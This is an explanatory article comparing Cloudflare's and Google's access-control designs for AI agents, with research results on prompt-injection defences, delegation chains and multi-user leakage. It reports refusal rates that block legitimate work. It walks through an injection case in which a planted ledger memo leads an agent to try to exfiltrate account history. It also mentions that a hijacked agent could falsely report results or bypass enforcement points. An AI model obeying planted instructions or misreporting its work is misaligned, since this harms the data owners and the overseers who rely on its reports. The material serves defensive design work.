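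Cloudflare calls its version of this rule the Trust Ratchet. The policy specifies in advance which events, such as reading protected data, remove permissions, and which permissions each event removes. The harness holds back the protected data until every enforcement point has confirmed the new restrictions, so the agent doesn't get the data if any of them fails to respond.

The lost permissions don't return during the task, even if a person would approve. Work that needs them has to start as a new task. Protected data carried into the new task keeps its restrictions unless an authorised step has lowered its classification.

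### A nightly reconciliation

Cloudflare illustrates the model with a finance team's agent that compares a processor's settlement report against two company ledgers each night and posts a short summary.

1. A scheduler starts the task. The agent gets ten minutes and five permissions: to fetch the processor's report, read each of the two ledgers, contact vendor support and post a result to the finance channel.
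2. The agent fetches the report. The policy classifies it as protected, so the harness holds it back and removes the agent's access to the processor and to vendor support. The network layer closes any open connections to them.
3. Once every enforcement point has confirmed the change, the harness releases the report, and the agent reads the two ledgers.
4. A memo in one ledger contains hidden instructions to attach the full account history to a support case. The agent tries to do so. The harness refuses, and the network layer would also block a direct connection to the same destination.
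5. The agent submits its result in a fixed format that allows a status and numerical totals but no free text. A trusted program checks and stores the result, then gives the agent an identifier. The agent can post only that stored result, and only to the finance channel.

The agent followed the hidden instructions in the memo, but the attack failed because the harness had removed the support permission before the agent could read the memo. The defence did not depend on detecting that the memo was hostile.

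The same sequence also hinders legitimate work. The template includes vendor support so the agent can handle certain exceptions, but the agent loses that permission when it receives the report, before it has compared anything. Handling an exception it found in the ledgers would require a new task. If the support case had to include account data, someone would also have to arrange an authorised reclassification. Cloudflare doesn't discuss this problem in the example, although it concedes that a broad policy will refuse harmless actions along with malicious ones.

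A hijacked agent could also misuse the permissions it still has. The fixed format leaves no room for the account history, but the agent could falsely report that the ledgers match. The program that checks the result would catch this only if it also recalculated the totals.

### Judging an action or ruling it out

Google's approach has a clear advantage when nobody can list the work in advance. A general assistant's user may ask for anything, so an administrator can't write a template for each request. Valente and Zalewski describe an attacker who buys a software contractor's stolen login and looks for sensitive documents outside the contractor's project. The system can block the attacker without a rule that names those documents, because it has already determined what they are about and what the contractor does. A genuine contractor with an unusual but legitimate need can ask the document's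 owner for access.

Cloudflare objects that an attacker can manipulate the evidence. Text that redirects an agent can also change what the agent appears to intend, for instance by making it describe a theft as an audit in its plan. Cloudflare would let inferred intent inform a risk assessment but not enforce a boundary. *From Alignment to Access Control* (2026) reports that manipulated instructions have defeated access checks made by language models. The objection applies less to personnel records, which a planted memo can't alter, than to an agent's own account of its plan. Beyond Zero uses both kinds of evidence, and its fixed rules limit what the engine can allow if that evidence misleads it.

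InfoQ's report on Valente and Zalewski also quotes critics who say access control should be deterministic, meaning the same request under the same conditions always gets the same answer. Cloudflare's model has this property, so a company can test a policy before an agent runs under it. The model's defence in the finance example didn't depend on detecting an attack.

Valente and Zalewski argue that static rules alone can't keep up with how a large company changes. Someone has to write Cloudflare's templates, get them right and keep them current. *ToolGuardian* (2026) points out that a deterministic rule isn't necessarily correct. If a template is too permissive, it will allow the same harmful action every time.

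Cloudflare would improve the templates by studying what agents do. If many successful runs never use a permission, the system proposes removing it. If repeated refusals coincide with failed work, it may propose adding one. A person decides whether to accept each proposal, because an attacker could repeat a forbidden request until it looked routine. Changes apply only to future tasks.

False refusals are a problem for other systems that track where sensitive data has gone. *Local Allow, Global Deny* (2026) describes such tracking as conservative by construction, which makes false alarms likely. It also notes that Fides, the strongest system of this kind in its survey, doesn't stop information from leaking through an agent's choices. For example, if an agent chooses between two harmless messages based on whether a merger is going ahead, its choice reveals the secret even though neither message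 contains it.

Google's system can challenge a doubtful request instead of refusing it, so a false alarm does less harm. But every challenge interrupts someone, and people who see too many stop reading them. Cloudflare cites the permission prompts in Windows, which users learned to click through.

Neither design can control traffic that avoids its enforcement points. Cloudflare acknowledges that its guarantees hold only if the agent cannot bypass the harness and the network layer, which is hard to ensure when an agent shares an engineer's laptop and browser. Google has a similar difficulty with other companies' software. Valente and Zalewski call on vendors to let customers use their own policy systems to decide whether to allow individual actions inside the vendors' applications.

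Neither company has published a test of the situations below, so the table gives what each design should do.

| Situation | Beyond Zero | Agent Access Model |
|---|---|---|
| The agent requests a confidential document unrelated to the user's work | Challenge | Refusal, unless the template includes the document |
| The agent tries to send protected data to a destination it could use earlier | Depends on the fixed rules and on whether the engine sees a risk | Refusal, if the policy removes that destination after the read |
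| The agent posts a false summary in the permitted format | Depends on whether the engine sees a risk | No refusal |
| An honest task takes an unexpected turn | Possibly a challenge, after which work can continue | Refusal until someone authorises a new task |
| The agent's traffic avoids the enforcement points | No check | No check |

A company could use both approaches, and Cloudflare says they fit together. Cloudflare's permission list would limit the actions an agent can attempt, and Google's engine could evaluate those that remain.

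Google already mixes fixed rules and AI judgement. Help Net Security's *Google’s $10,000 refund test shows why AI agents need zero trust* (2026) describes a Google demonstration in which a customer with a $149 order tells an AI support agent to refund $10,000. A gateway outside the model applies fixed transaction limits and can block the refund however persuasive the customer is. Google's *How Gemini’s defense-in-depth approach works* describes a Gemini agent in which rules handle some commands quickly, a language model vets commands, and a separate agent evaluates proposed actions.

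### AI as the judge of 160 requests

*Agentic-ZTA* (Roy, Praharaj and colleagues, 2026) tests whether language models can make access decisions themselves. Its version of the SP 800-207 policy decision point consists of a coordinating agent and eight specialists, all running on the same Llama 3.1 model. Three core specialists check identity, certificates and known threats, and any of them can refuse a request outright. If none does, others check, for example, the device's condition and recent logs.

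Each specialist gives a trust score *s* and a confidence *c*, both between 0 and 1. The system combines them into a weighted average:

T = (sum of *c* × *s*) ÷ (sum of *c*)

It allows the request if T reaches a threshold, which is 0.85 for the classified network in the example. Four specialists with confidences of 0.95, 0.70, 0.70 and 0.95 examine a drone's request and all give it a score of 1, so T is 1. If the device specialist, whose confidence is 0.70, had given a score of 0.5 instead, T would be 2.95 ÷ 3.30, or about 0.89, and the drone would still get access. Averaging can therefore hide a serious doubt about the device.

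The researchers tested the system on 160 artificial requests in a simulated military network. They designed half to deserve access and half to deserve refusal, because of faults such as failed multifactor authentication, outdated patches or several sessions at once. The system decided 95% correctly. It wrongly allowed three requests and wrongly refused five. (The published table of outcomes adds up to 78 and 82 requests instead of 80 of each, but the number of errors is the same.)

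The researchers also wrote the same policies as ordinary if-then rules. Those rules got all 160 requests right.

| | Language-model agents | If-then rules |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions | 95% | 100% |
| Requests wrongly allowed | 3 | 0 |
| Requests wrongly refused | 5 | 0 |
| Time for one decision | About 46 to 134 seconds | 0.7 milliseconds |

If the rate of wrongful refusals held in practice, an agent that took 1,000 legitimate actions a day would be wrongly stopped about 60 times a day. The rate of wrongly allowed requests is less certain because it is based on only three cases, and the true rate could be as high as about 11%, at 95% confidence.

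The result supports Cloudflare's preference for fixed rules where a company can write down what matters. It's weaker evidence against Beyond Zero, because simple rules could check for the faults in the artificial requests, which left little for judgement to add. Roy and colleagues argue that AI would do better with new kinds of attack, but they didn't test that. They also didn't test hidden instructions, which might affect several specialists at once because they all use the same model.

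The decisions were slow partly because the researchers ran the model without a graphics processor. Even so, the delays show why Google wants to prepare facts in advance rather than consult a model about every request.

### Narrow permissions under attack

Other researchers have tested task-specific restrictions against hidden instructions, and *MetaPermit* (2026) summarises several of their results. One system writes a policy for each task and can then only tighten it. On AgentDojo, a benchmark that plants hostile instructions in material an agent reads, it cut the share of attacks that succeeded from 39.9% to 1.0%. On the ASB benchmark, it cut the share from 70.3% to 3.9%.

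These figures support Cloudflare's principle that permissions should only shrink, though they don't test Cloudflare's design. They also don't show that a company can do without AI judgement, because a language model writes the policies in that system. *MetaPermit* warns that language models can produce different policies for similar tasks.

Strict control can also make an agent less useful. On AgentDojo, almost no attacks succeeded against a system that separates planning from reading untrusted data and limits where data can flow. Its utility, a measure of how much of the assigned work gets done, was 77%, and the model processed 2.8 times as much text. Another system, which restricts an agent to a planned sequence of tool calls, kept successful attacks below 1% with 67% utility, but worked poorly when the right next step depended on what a tool returned.

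### Warnings passed along a chain of agents

One agent often hands part of a task to another, which may hand part of that to a third. *Agent-ZTA*, a separate proposal despite the similar name, sets out how a problem at one agent should affect the others. Its evidence is formal arguments and worked cases that follow from its own rules, and it reports no experiments.

Suppose a user gives agent A a task. A passes part of it to agent B, which passes part of that to agent C. C has permission to read and write a file. A monitoring system then reports that A may be compromised. C's credential is still valid, so a check of C alone would let it continue. Under *Agent-ZTA*'s sample policy, C can still read the file but can no longer write to it. C also loses write access if the record of A's condition is missing or out of date.

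Warnings can also travel the other way. If C reads untrusted material and the monitor reports it, the system can put that branch of the work into a restricted "jail" mode and reassess what B may do there, while B's unrelated work continues. An agent's permissions are always a subset of those it originally received, so a change in security state can remove permissions but can't add new ones.

*Agent-ZTA* combines elements of both companies' approaches. Its consequences are fixed, like Cloudflare's, but they begin only after an outside monitor detects a problem. If the monitor misses a compromise, the chain continues as usual. Cloudflare's Trust Ratchet, by contrast, can respond when an agent reads protected data, which the harness observes directly. *Agent-ZTA* can also restore permissions when an agent recovers, while Cloudflare requires a new task.

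### One agent with several users

Cloudflare's model assumes that each task has a single source of authority. The company says it has no complete solution yet for an agent that serves a whole team. Suppose Alice may see revenue figures and Bob may not. The agent summarises a discussion using a source only Alice can read, and Bob then asks a question about it. An answer based on that source would leak Alice's data to Bob, even though the agent had permission to read it.

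Cloudflare cites measurements suggesting that language models handle such situations badly. In CI-Work, a benchmark of simulated office tasks, agents violated privacy expectations in 15.8% to 50.9% of cases. Cloudflare suggests labelling each item with the permissions under which the agent obtained it, then comparing those labels with the rights of the person asking. The labels would have to stay attached to the items while the model combines many of them into one answer, and Cloudflare says the model can't be relied on to preserve them. For now, a company can run a separate agent task for each person or limit a shared agent to what everyone in the group may see. Either choice gives up some of the shared context that makes a team agent useful.
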